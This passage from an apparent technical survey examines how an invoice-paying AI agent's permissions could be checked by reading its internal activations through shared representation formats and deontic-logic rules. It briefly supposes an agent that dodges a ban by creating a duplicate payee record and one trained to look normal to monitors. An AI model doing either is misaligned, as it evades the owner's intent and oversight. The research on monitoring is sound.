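where h is one representation common to all the models and Qₘ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The adapter for each model would then be just Qₘ reversed.

The language models behind today's agents do not meet these conditions. They learn to predict the next token, so their training pairs consist of a passage and its continuation, which share wording and style as well as subject matter. Balestriero and LeCun argue that a network trained this way uses some of its dimensions to represent wording, and that no rotation can match those dimensions to the dimensions of a model that receives different data about the same scene. They trained a text model with 109 million weights on pairs of descriptions of the same scene. Its neighbour score with an image model was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. Convergence therefore depends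 on the training method, and scale alone is an inefficient way to increase it.

A second theorem covers models whose training pairs differ. For representations with k dimensions, the typical distance between two models after the best rotation is at most

(2√2 / δ) × √k × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ record how strongly each model's training pairs connect world states, and δ is the gap in strength between the weakest direction the model keeps and the strongest one it drops. Balestriero and LeCun infer that directions whose strength is well separated from the rest should align, while the weakest need not align at all. A concept as rare as "about to edit a payee's bank details without confirmation" probably has one of the weakest directions. The theorem is about idealised JEPAs, so this argument is only suggestive for language models, but it is consistent with the evidence that rare entries in SharedSAE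 carried over poorly.

### How far rotations go in practice

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, tried to bring many existing models together using only rotations and reflections. They put each model's activations for the same texts into a table Xᵢ, with one row for each text, and added zeros until all the tables were equally wide. Starting from the average table M, they repeated two steps until M stopped changing:

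Tᵢ = the rotation R that makes ‖XᵢR − M‖ smallest

M = the average of all the rotated tables XᵢTᵢ

Rotations preserve every distance between a model's activations, so they cannot do any of the model's reasoning and are a strict test of what models already have in common. Saha and colleagues rotated the activations of twelve language models for 300 new texts. The nearest activation in another model belonged to the same text 55% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

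The method also gives each input its own score, which is the average similarity of its rotated activations across models. Among image models, typical, unambiguous pictures scored highest and cluttered or unusual ones scored lowest, and much the same pictures scored low in very different groups of models. If this holds for invoices, a shared format would be least reliable on the unusual ones, where the owner most wants a forecast. The score might also help with this problem, because the rule could return *undecided* for any input that scores low across a panel of reference models. The owner would then have to run the whole panel on every invoice.

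### Why one model can have many dictionaries

Even if two models represent invoices identically, two research teams may describe those representations with different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions met a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

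Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their dictionary entries on Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 entries. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The owner of the invoice agent might therefore find an entry for changed bank details in one dictionary but not in another, only because the seeds differed.

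Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a dictionary entry reappeared about 75% of the time. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though with a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule. Most entries reappeared in either nearly every run or hardly any. The unstable entries mostly represented spelling and punctuation. Deleting these did little harm, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable entries as stable ones.

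The unstable entries also covered much the same region of activation space each time, though they divided it differently. Suppose a region has three dimensions. One SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Each set consists of three directions at right angles and spans the whole region, but the cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other is never more than 2/3. By the 0.7 threshold, the two dictionaries therefore have no entry in common. A rule that names an entry in the first dictionary would have no counterpart in the second. A probe is a direction in the region itself, so it would not depend on either dictionary.

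A shared format can avoid much of this trouble if everyone agrees to use the same frozen dictionary, as SharedSAE intends. Repeated training can help to choose that dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected entries from several SAEs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones, and recovered nearly the usual explained variance after brief further training.

That procedure could still discard the entry the owner needs. Unstable entries fired less than half as often as stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues judged the importance of these entries by their average effect on reconstruction and prediction, and a rare feature barely changes that average.

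There may also be no correct list of dictionary entries. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that the entries change with the size of the dictionary and argued that they are not natural units of analysis. They also cite Heap and colleagues, who obtained plausible descriptions of entries from SAEs trained on networks with random weights. Accounts of a whole computation are ambiguous in the same way, as the networks for modular addition showed. If several descriptions fit equally well, more data won't settle which is true. A permission rule can still work, provided somebody tests the chosen entries against the agent's behaviour instead of relying on their labels.

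### Tokenizers, width and depth

Differences between tokenizers are mostly an engineering problem. Kim and colleagues used only the points in a text where every model's tokenizer ends a token. When they left out one model and found these points using the others, the omitted model's tokenizer also ended a token at 99.8% or more of them. Long numbers, such as bank account numbers without spaces, still cause difficulty.

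A common representation can lose information when it is narrower than a model's activations. OLMo's activations have 4,096 numbers and the Bus has 3,072, so the linear part of OLMo's encoder must discard at least 1,024 directions. Kim and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for OLMo's low explained variance. A wider Bus would remove the limit for OLMo, but it would take more compute, and a model with even wider activations would face the same limit.

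Depth is harder to match because a layer has no natural counterpart in a model with a different number of layers. Kim and colleagues read most models halfway through. Herbst and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, and found that a language model and a text-embedding model agreed best across many of their early and middle layers. None of the pairs they tested agreed best at the final layers. A language model's final layers are closest to the choice of the next word or action, so the layers that are easiest to compare may come too early to reveal whether the invoice agent will ask or pay.

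### Different mechanisms

A transformer's attention can look back at any earlier token. A state space model, such as Mamba, instead compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, asked whether this leads to different features. They ran Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on ten million tokens of Wikipedia, with an SAE for each. For every Mamba feature m they looked for the Pythia feature p with the highest overlap:

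J(m, p) = positions where both fire / positions where at least one fires

Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98% of the 12,288 Mamba features were aligned, but they counted any overlap above 0.35 as aligned, and the highest overlap in the study was 0.41. If two features fire equally often, an overlap of 0.35 means that only about half of their firings coincide. Features that fire often can also overlap this much by chance, and two unrelated features that each fire at 55% of positions would have an overlap of about 0.38. They chose their thresholds after seeing the scores and leave a comparison with random pairs to future work. The two dictionaries also differed in size and training. The study is weak evidence for alignment, though they mention that Wang and colleagues also found broad agreement between Mamba and Pythia with a different measure.

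The few exceptions may be more relevant to invoices than the headline figure is, because invoices are full of tables, reference codes and account numbers. One Pythia feature fired on the line break after a time in a table. The closest Mamba feature fired there too, but also on slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters inside foreign words. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to lump together rare formatting details, but one pair of features can't establish that.

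SharedSAE provides better evidence, since its frozen dictionary worked almost as well for the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B as for ordinary transformers. A change of mechanism evidently doesn't rule out a shared dictionary, although a quarter of that model's layers were still ordinary transformer layers.

Among other designs, mixture-of-experts models should cause little trouble. They send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, but their layers still share one residual stream, so an adapter can read them at the usual place, although a circuit could vary with the route a token takes. Diffusion language models and models that reason in latent form could cause a lot more trouble. SharedSAE and the Bus both match models at points where each has processed exactly the text up to a given word. A diffusion model may never reach such a point, because it revises many words at once over several steps.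 Models that reason in latent form pass activations back to themselves without writing down each step, so the intermediate steps have no text by which to match them with another model's. Researchers could perhaps match such models at shared events instead, such as the moment just before an agent calls a payment tool, but they would have far fewer events than ordinary tokens to train on.

### Models that do not align

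In the Bus experiments, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then used it to find the matching text among 4,096. Each map found the right text either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and they kept only the successful candidates for the main study. They also added ten models with one to fifteen billion weights, and all ten matched texts almost perfectly. But these came from the same four model families used to train the Bus, so they are stronger evidence that the format works for new sizes or versions of familiar models than that it works for unfamiliar ones.

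A model that fails the screen may still be compatible, because the screen used only one kind of map and one reference model. The result of such a test can depend heavily on the map. With rotations alone, Saha and colleagues could match Qwen2.5-7B's texts to other models' only 65% of the time when choosing among 300, whereas the model's trained adapter for the Bus was right at least 99.9% of the time. The two studies used different texts and compared Qwen with different models, so the map may not account for the whole gap. A more flexible map might also let some of the failed models pass, but it would bring back the risk that the adapter does reasoning of its own.

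Kim and colleagues cite a study of linear alignment by Gorbett and Jana as further evidence that some models are hard to align. They also cite Zhang and Xin's negative result on moving activations between Pythia models, and conclude from it that similar geometry does not guarantee that the receiving model can use a translated activation. Even if the invoice agent gets a good matching score, evaluators would therefore still need to test whether the receiving model can use the translated activations.

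Vendors may be able to build compatibility into a model. Balestriero and LeCun's experiments show that the choice of training pairs can greatly change how well a text model aligns with an image model. A vendor might likewise train an agent to keep its internals close to an agreed format. This might make the agent less capable, and it might teach the agent to look normal in the format without changing what it does.

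### When the vendor keeps the internals private

Customers who use a model over the internet normally receive its text but not its activations. Researchers could build SharedSAE and the Bus because they used models whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic's researchers could read Claude's activations because their company made it. The owners of most commercial agents therefore cannot compute Eₘ(hₘ(x)).

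The vendor could do the translation itself. The reference points for joining the Bus come from four openly available models, so the vendor could fit an adapter without showing anyone its weights. It could then send either the translated activation z or only the result of the permission rule.

Sending z would let the owner apply their own rule, but it would reveal a lot about the model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a decoder could recover about 97% of the variance in most models' activations from z, and competitors might use such records to copy the model. Sending only the verdict would reveal much less, but the owner would have to trust that the vendor had used the agreed adapter and had applied it to the same model that answered the email. An independent auditor with access to the vendor's systems could check both, and could also check whether the adapter gives the same readings on an untrained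 copy of the model. Secrecy is therefore a commercial and legal obstacle that a contract or law could remove without any scientific advance.

### Concepts that no earlier model had

An ontology here is the set of things and properties a model uses to represent the world. A permission rule is written in the shared format's ontology, but a stronger model may use a different one. Researchers call this problem ontology mismatch, and it may never go away completely.

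Suppose the rule forbids changing a payee's bank details without confirmation. Later, suppliers start to use a payment service that creates a new account number for every invoice and passes the money on. A newer agent represents each payment as a route through this service and has no feature for "the payee's bank details". If that phrase means the account number on the invoice, the details change every time, but if it means the supplier's own account, they stay the same. An encoder could be made to fit either reading, and the new agent's activations would not determine which one the owner meant.

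Conversely, the new model may represent something that the shared format cannot express. Huh and colleagues accept that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot converge. They suggest that the poorer representation will match the richer one only as far as the information in both allows. GB-SAE's shared dictionary, for example, left out part of what CLIP represented. If an agent learns to recognise a new type of fraud, and none of the models used to build the dictionary had a feature for it, the translation may describe a fraudulent invoice and a legitimate one in the same way.

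Adding an entry for the new concept solves only part of the problem, because evaluators must also train the encoder to apply it correctly. Suppose the agent can detect a forged email from subtle signs that no person would notice. Evaluators want the entry "the owner has confirmed this edit" to be active only when the agent takes the confirmation to be genuine, so they fit the encoder to emails they have labelled themselves. An encoder that activates the entry when the agent concludes the confirmation is genuine would fit these labels, but so would one that activates it when the email would convince a person, since the evaluators can label only the emails they are able to judge. If a forgery fooled people but not the agent, only the second encoder would activate the entry, and the rule would then permit the payment. AI safety researchers call the task of extracting a model's own knowledge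 "eliciting latent knowledge".

More labels from the same evaluators would not distinguish the two encoders. Interventions might, because changing the agent's internal judgment of the email should change the first encoder's output but not the second's. However, the evaluators would first have to find that judgment in the agent's activations, which is close to the problem they started with. It would also help to test the encoders on emails the evaluators forged themselves, because they would know those emails are fake, but they can only use tricks they have thought of.

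If the convergence hypothesis is right and stronger models refine a common picture of the world, old concepts should survive as combinations of new ones, and a simple adapter might recover them. For example, "money goes to an account that the owner has not approved" could probably be built from the concepts of a model that represents payments as routes. However, the evidence for convergence is best for broad categories, and a rule about confirmation depends on a fine distinction. An evaluator can also detect from a poor reconstruction that a model is using a new concept, though probably not if the concept is rare.

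## How can "permitted" be written down precisely?

Even if the shared format had reliable entries for "about to edit a payee's bank details" and "the owner has confirmed this edit", somebody would still have to write the rule that turns those entries into a verdict. The owner's plain-English instruction, never to change bank details without confirmation, doesn't cover what the agent should do after breaking it, or whether the agent may do things the owner never thought to mention.

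### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), medieval Islamic and European thinkers already studied parts of it, and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p". The other two operators follow from this one:

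P p = ¬O ¬p (p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)

F p = O ¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, explains the operators through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. Some of these worlds are acceptable. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. For the invoice agent, a world could be one way a working day might go. If no acceptable day includes an unconfirmed edit, unconfirmed edits are forbidden. If the agent pays before noon on some acceptable days and after noon on others, both times are permitted.

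The system also assumes that at least one world is acceptable. This rules out conflicting duties, because if p and its opposite were both obligatory, p would have to be both true and false in that world.

This scheme classifies every act as either permitted or forbidden. That works if somebody has already sorted every possible day into acceptable or unacceptable, but the owner has written only a few sentences.

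### Behaviour that no rule mentions

Suppose the agent receives the note about new bank details and, instead of editing the supplier's record, creates a second record under the same name with the new account number and pays that account. The owner banned changes to a payee's details, and the agent has not changed any.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) distinguishes two meanings of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if the code of rules does not prohibit it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it, often as an exception to a ban. The second record is only weakly permitted, since no rule forbids or allows it. The choice of definition can therefore determine whether behaviour nobody foresaw counts as permitted, even if the readings of the agent's internals are perfect.

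Strong permission is safer here, but the owner can't demand it for everything, because the agent also opens attachments, sorts mail and looks up postcodes, and no list of allowed acts would be complete. The owner could reasonably compromise by requiring strong permission for any act that affects where money goes and accepting weak permission for the rest. The owner would still have to define which acts affect where money goes, but this is easier than foreseeing every trick.

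Weak permission has a less obvious problem when rules conflict. Suppose the owner has also told the agent to keep supplier records up to date. The note then triggers both the ban and the duty to update. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* uses a sceptical logic, in which neither of two conflicting conclusions follows unless somebody has specified which rule is stronger. Without that ranking, it doesn't follow that the edit is forbidden, so the edit is weakly permitted. The owner can prevent this by ranking the ban above the duty to update, but only after noticing the conflict.

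### The invoice rule as a formula

Let e mean that the agent edits a payee's bank details and c that the owner has confirmed the edit. The ban is then a conditional prohibition:

¬c → F e

This formula ignores time. If the agent makes the edit at 9:00 and the owner confirms it at 9:05, that evening's records will show both an edit and a confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes goal norms, which depend only on the state an action leads to, and process norms, which also cover the states along the way. The owner needs a process norm, because a confirmation that comes after the edit may also come after the payment.

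A temporal rule puts the events in order. For every payee p, account number n and time t:

edit(p, n, t) → there is an earlier time s with confirm(p, n, s)

Naming the payee and the account number closes one gap, since a confirmation for one supplier no longer covers an edit for another. But there is still a gap. Suppose the owner confirms account A in March and account B in May. In July, a fraudster who has gained control of the old account A asks the agent to switch back. The confirmation from March satisfies the formula, so the rule allows the edit. To prevent this, the owner can add a condition:

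and nobody has edited p's details between s and t

Each confirmation now allows only one edit. None of this was in the English sentence, although the owner would surely have agreed to it if asked.

Laws also contain rules about the order of events. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) analyses the logical structure of the EU's main law on AI and finds many duties to do something before a certain event. For example, importers must check that a high-risk AI system conforms to the law before they put it on the market.

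Other duties begin with an act. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) describes an agent that unlocks a door and thereby acquires a duty to get it locked again. In the paper's formal system, a duty stays in force until something explicitly ends it. The invoice agent could acquire such a duty by asking the owner for confirmation, since it must then hold the payment until the answer arrives. The answer may come forty emails later, when the agent's activations may no longer contain a trace of the duty. A permission rule therefore needs its own record of open duties and can't rely on a single reading of the agent's internals.

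### After the agent has broken the ban

The owner would also want a rule that if the agent does make an unconfirmed edit, it should alert the owner at once. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after somebody has violated another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations cause serious problems for formal logics of obligation, using the example of a man who ought to go to help his neighbours but doesn't.

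Let u mean that the agent makes an unconfirmed edit and a that it sends the owner an alert about one. The invoice version of Chisholm's puzzle has four statements:

1. The agent ought not to make an unconfirmed edit: O ¬u
2. It ought to be that if the agent makes no such edit, it sends no alert: O(¬u → ¬a)
3. If the agent makes such an edit, it ought to send an alert: u → O a
4. The agent makes such an edit: u

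These four statements fit together in English but contradict each other in standard deontic logic. The first statement means that no acceptable world contains an unconfirmed edit. The second means that no acceptable world without such an edit contains an alert, so O ¬a follows. But the last two statements imply O a, so the agent both ought to send the alert and ought not to send it.

Rewriting the second or third statement does not help. If the third becomes O(u → a), the same form as the second, it follows from the first, because u is false in every acceptable world and an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false. By the same reasoning, it would also be obligatory that if the agent makes an unconfirmed edit, it deletes the logs. If the second instead becomes ¬u → O ¬a, it follows from the fourth and so adds nothing.

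Allowing conflicting duties does not help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that a single conflict then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden in any logic of this family. A rule-checker built on such a logic would become useless at the first breach, just when the owner needs to know what should happen next. The logic also yields O(¬u ∧ a), which means that the agent ought both to refrain from the edit and to report having made it.

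### Logics that can handle a breach

The most popular repair is dyadic deontic logic, which has a special operator for conditional duties. O(q | p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". In an early version by Bengt Hansson, it is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. This requires a ranking of worlds instead of a division into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For the invoice agent, the ranking could be:

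| Unconfirmed edit | Alert | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 (best) |
| No | Yes, a false alarm | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | No | 4 (worst) |

The best world overall has no unconfirmed edit, so the ban holds. Of the two worlds without such an edit, the better one has no alert, and of the two with such an edit, the better one has an alert. All the owner's instructions are now true together, even after the agent has broken the ban.

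In dyadic logic, however, we can't automatically conclude "the agent ought to send an alert" from "given u, the agent ought to send an alert" and "u is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what the point of a conditional duty is if we can never draw this conclusion. Defenders of dyadic logic often allow it only when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more.

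This restriction is important for a rule that judges behaviour in advance. Suppose a reading of the agent's internals correctly shows that it is going to send money to a fraudster. Given that it will send the money, sending a little is better than sending a lot. Without the restriction, this would imply that the agent ought to send a little. But the agent can still send nothing, so the rule should never treat the predicted breach as one that has already happened, and the original ban should remain in force until the payment has gone through.

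Defeasible logic is another repair. Its rules hold by default but give way to contrary information, so it suits exceptions. For example, the owner might add that the accountant's confirmation is enough while the owner is on holiday. The new rule would then override the ban in those cases without anyone having to rewrite it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Bonevac's defeasible solution to Chisholm's puzzle, in which the duty to send the alert takes precedence over the duty not to. It objects that such a solution may blur the difference between violating and overriding a duty. The agent has done nothing wrong if the accountant confirms an edit during the owner's holiday. If nobody confirms it, the agent has broken the ban, even if it sends the alert. An audit has to separate these cases, so the invoice rule probably needs defeasible rules for its exceptions and a dyadic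 duty for breaches.

### Facts about the world and facts about the model

In these formulas, c is a fact about the world, but the confirmation entry in the translated activation z shows at most b, which means that the agent believes the owner has confirmed.

Either b or c can be true while the other is false. If a forged email fools the agent, b is true and c is false. If the owner has confirmed but the agent has overlooked the message, c is true and b is false. A rule about c forbids the edit in the first case and permits it in the second, while a rule about b does the reverse. Someone who wants to protect the money needs the rule about c. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted may care more about b, because an agent that makes an edit it believes is unconfirmed can satisfy the rule about c only by luck.

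A rule that refers to c therefore needs a second input. Instead of R(z), it has the form

R(z, w) = permitted, forbidden or undecided

where w is a record of facts from outside the model, such as a log of the owner's confirmations in the accounts system. For behaviour that nobody has seen yet, this record doesn't exist, so the evaluator has to supply an imagined one. The verdict is then conditional, for example "forbidden if the owner has not confirmed".

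The EU AI Act contains a further standard. Lawniczak points out that the Act's duty to correct a faulty high-risk system applies to providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that the system does not conform. A provider can have reason to believe this without believing it. If the owner adopts this standard, an agent that falls for a clumsy forgery has still broken the rule, because it had reason to doubt the email. To apply the standard, R needs the email itself as well as the agent's belief about it.

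Some duties depend on knowledge in a more basic way. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, discusses a well-known puzzle about ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts. Rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and can block only one against rising water. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live. If they block the wrong one, all ten die, and if they block neither, one dies. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, although anyone who knew where the miners were would do better to block that shaft.

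Asking the owner for confirmation is a similar choice. It is right only because the agent doesn't know whether the request is genuine. If it knew, it would pay a genuine request and refuse a fake one without asking. In Cignarale's logic, an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value across the worlds it cannot rule out. So far, the logic assigns these worlds equal probability, which would give a far-fetched fraud the same weight as an ordinary change of bank.

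The owner also has to decide whether a rule is about acts, outcomes or intentions, because each requires different information:

| Rule | What it is about | What R needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not save new bank details before the owner confirms them | An act | The agent's tool calls and the log of confirmations |
| No money may reach a fraudster | An outcome | Bank records, and knowledge of who owns the account |
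| Do not save new details unless you believe the owner has confirmed them | An act and a belief | Tool calls and the agent's internals |
| Do not try to mislead the owner | An intention | The agent's internals, along with its messages |

Internals can help forecast an act, but once the act has happened, the tool calls are better evidence of it. Internals may be the most direct evidence of beliefs and intentions. They can't establish an outcome, which also depends on the bank and the fraudster.

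Even rules about acts differ in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a duty not to light a candle from a duty to bring it about that the candle is not lit. Someone with the second duty also has to stop other people from lighting it. An invoice agent with the second kind of duty would have to stop a bookkeeper from editing the record, which the owner almost certainly doesn't want.

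### Formal rules and written policies

AI developers already publish policies, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. The owner could write a page of this kind instead of a formula.

Everyone who applies the formula to the same inputs gets the same verdict, and software can search it for contradictions before the agent starts work. The written policy covers far more situations. For example, "be careful with anything that affects where money goes" applies to the second payee record, which the formal ban missed. But somebody has to interpret that sentence each time, and two careful readers, or two language models, may disagree.

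Lawniczak translated some of the EU AI Act's rules into logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. Standard deontic logic was enough for the list of prohibited AI practices. Dyadic deontic logic handled selected contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the provider's duty to correct a system that breaks the rules. The automated tools could verify correct conclusions, find counterexamples to incorrect ones, and show that a set of rules was consistent.

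Rules that apply only to particular agents, such as providers or importers, were harder. For one logic designed for such rules, the software found no example that satisfied all the axioms, probably because every such example is infinite. An extension of dyadic logic with more flexible rules about agents had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. The experiments did not cover beliefs, exceptions or vague terms. Even the short invoice rule involves a particular agent, an order of events, an exception for holidays and perhaps a belief, so it combines several features that were difficult or untested.

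Translation also forces choices that the original wording leaves open. One of the study's formulas implies that a provider whose system complies with the Act must not take corrective action, though according to a footnote "need not" might be a better reading. The invoice rule has the same ambiguity. Its second statement prohibits false alarms, but the owner may only have meant that no alert is needed when nothing has gone wrong. Formalisation helps by raising the question early, but a logician might answer it wrongly without telling the owner.

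Vague terms are the hardest to write down precisely. The Act allows the police to use live facial recognition in public places only where "strictly necessary" for certain purposes, and a formula can't define where strict necessity begins. Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, likewise argue that norms such as fairness resist strict logical definition, and they propose scores instead. Each norm i gets a number φᵢ, which is negative if an act violates the norm, and a weight αᵢ. They then calculate two totals:

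overall score = Σ αᵢ φᵢ

violation = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

Suppose an unconfirmed edit scores +3 for prompt payment and −1 for confirmation, each with a weight of 1. Its overall score is 2, because promptness makes up for the missing confirmation. Its violation total is 1, because that total excludes the positive score. A permission rule should therefore use the violation total. Somebody still has to choose the scales and weights, and those choices can be as debatable as the meaning of "strictly necessary".

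The owner could use a formula for the few acts that could lose a lot of money and a written policy for everything else. The policy would also help improve the formula, since the formula has usually missed something when the two disagree.

### Why two verdicts are not enough

We earlier used *undecided* for a translation too poor to support a judgement, but the rules can also leave a case open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a normative gap and gives the example of a website that stores people's search data before any law has dealt with the practice. Standard deontic logic has no room for gaps, because in it every act must be permitted or forbidden. We can allow for them by asking what follows from a particular set of rules. The owner's rules, for example, may imply neither that creating a second record is permitted nor that it is forbidden.

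*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) represents permission using answer set programming, a style of logic programming with two kinds of negation. Strong negation of p holds only if the program can prove that p is false. Default negation of p holds whenever the program fails to prove p. If the program can prove neither p nor its opposite, p is unknown.

The two negations are easy to confuse, which can be dangerous. The program uses default negation when it treats an edit as unconfirmed because it can't prove that the owner has confirmed it. This is cautious, since it blocks the payment. Treating an act as permitted because the program can't prove that it is forbidden also uses default negation, but this is reckless, since it lets the payment through.

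A rule with three verdicts could work like this:

- *forbidden* if a ban applies and no stronger rule overrides it;
- *permitted* if an explicit permission applies and no ban of equal or greater strength does;
- *undecided* in all other cases.

To keep harmless work out of the last group, the owner can add a blanket permission for acts that don't affect where money goes. The group will still include gaps in the rules, borderline cases of vague terms, missing facts and unreliable readings. The overall rule should also return *undecided* when two rules of equal strength conflict, so the owner would need to exclude such conflicts from the first line. It should record the reason for each *undecided* result, because the owner needs to write a new rule to fill a gap but only needs to check the log for a missing fact.

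If the rule returns the third verdict, *undecided*, for 2% of 10,000 invoices, somebody has to review 200 of them. A rule that always returned *undecided* would never give a wrong answer, so evaluators have to report how often a rule returns it alongside the rule's error rate. The owner must also decide what the agent does while it waits for a review. Holding the payment is a sensible default when a supplier's bank details change. But if the undecided act is an attempt to cancel a fraudulent payment before the bank processes it, waiting could lose the money.

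## Can permission rules be applied to internal states?

Researchers have applied logical rules to readings of a network's internals. These rules are much simpler than the invoice rule because they include no duties, exceptions or order of events. They are still a useful test of how a formula performs when its inputs come from activations.

### Rules about concepts in images

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wrote rules for an image classifier in a language they call Con-spec. Its basic statement compares how strongly two concepts are present in an image. One of their examples is

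predict(truck) → wheels > ears

If a classifier labels an image as a truck, its internal state should represent wheels more strongly than ears. A classifier that breaks this rule may be choosing its labels for the wrong reasons.

To measure "wheels" in the classifier's activations, Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, which places images and captions in one space. They averaged CLIP's activations for several captions about each concept, which gave a direction q for the concept. They then fitted a map from the classifier's activation w to CLIP's space:

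z = Mw + d

The strength of a concept is the cosine between z and q. CLIP's space therefore serves as the shared format and the map as the adapter. The map's explained variance on test images was 0.786.

The classifier, ResNet18, sorted images into ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. Mangal and colleagues used people's annotations of the images to derive 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as that wheels should be represented more strongly than wings for trucks. The comparisons for trucks held on most test images of trucks, except the comparisons that involved text.

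They then looked for violations beyond the test images. For each class, they defined a box in activation space that ran, along each of the 512 dimensions, from the lowest to the highest value among images the classifier had put in that class. A solver searched the box for an activation that the classifier would label "truck" even though ears outweighed wheels. The search involved only linear inequalities, because the classifier's last step is a single linear layer and the length of z cancels out of the comparison. Each search took seconds at most. If the solver finds no such activation, the rule holds everywhere in the box, including for untested images whose activations fall inside it.

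The rules held only in small regions. Smaller boxes had smaller violations, and in three boxes the solver found no violation of any rule, but each of those contained only one possible activation. The violations are partly due to the use of boxes, because a box with 512 dimensions includes many combinations of values that no photograph would produce. A violation may therefore have nothing to do with real pictures.

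A successful proof would also depend on how CLIP represents "wheels". In one test image, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP classified the image correctly, but ResNet18's activation was still classified as a ship after translation into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two spaces do not align perfectly. The result is fairly encouraging for anyone evaluating ResNet18, because the translation preserved its mistake.

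A later study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), analyses the same kind of comparison statistically rather than by formal proof, to locate faults and monitor a model while it runs.

### Searching for an input that breaks the rule

A solver's counterexample is an activation, and there may be no image that produces it. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to search among images instead. One of their rules is

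red and octagonal → stop sign

The search starts from an image that satisfies the rule and looks for a tiny change after which the network still detects "red" and "octagonal" but no longer detects "stop sign". Linear probes on the network's hidden layers would measure "red" and "octagonal".

Each reading is a number between 0 and 1, so the rule can be broken to a degree. If we use multiplication for "and", the degree is

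red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

For readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. The search changes the image to raise this number.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that adding conditions to a rule never enlarges the set of outputs that count as failures. For example, an image that loses the label "stop sign" counts as a failure only if the network still detects the red and the octagon. They expect the added conditions to make the search for failures more efficient and its results more useful for retraining, but they had not yet run the planned experiments when they wrote this position paper. A counterexample may also result from a faulty probe for "red" rather than from the network's own logic.

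They criticise Con-spec for relying on CLIP, which can be imprecise about terms that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon".

### How GAVEL works

GAVEL applies rules to language models while they write. Rozenfeld and colleagues took the idea from cybersecurity, where organisations share rules for detecting attacks. GAVEL has 23 *cognitive elements*. Some are instructions to the user, such as to click a link. Others are tasks such as creating content, behaviours such as making threats, or topics such as taxation.

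GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each element. To train a detector for threats, Rozenfeld and colleagues asked the monitored model to think about making threats while revising each threatening text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. Having the model only read the texts gave a weaker signal. They recorded the attention outputs in the middle and later layers because detectors trained on them found 95.5% of positive cases, compared with 82.3% for the MLPs.

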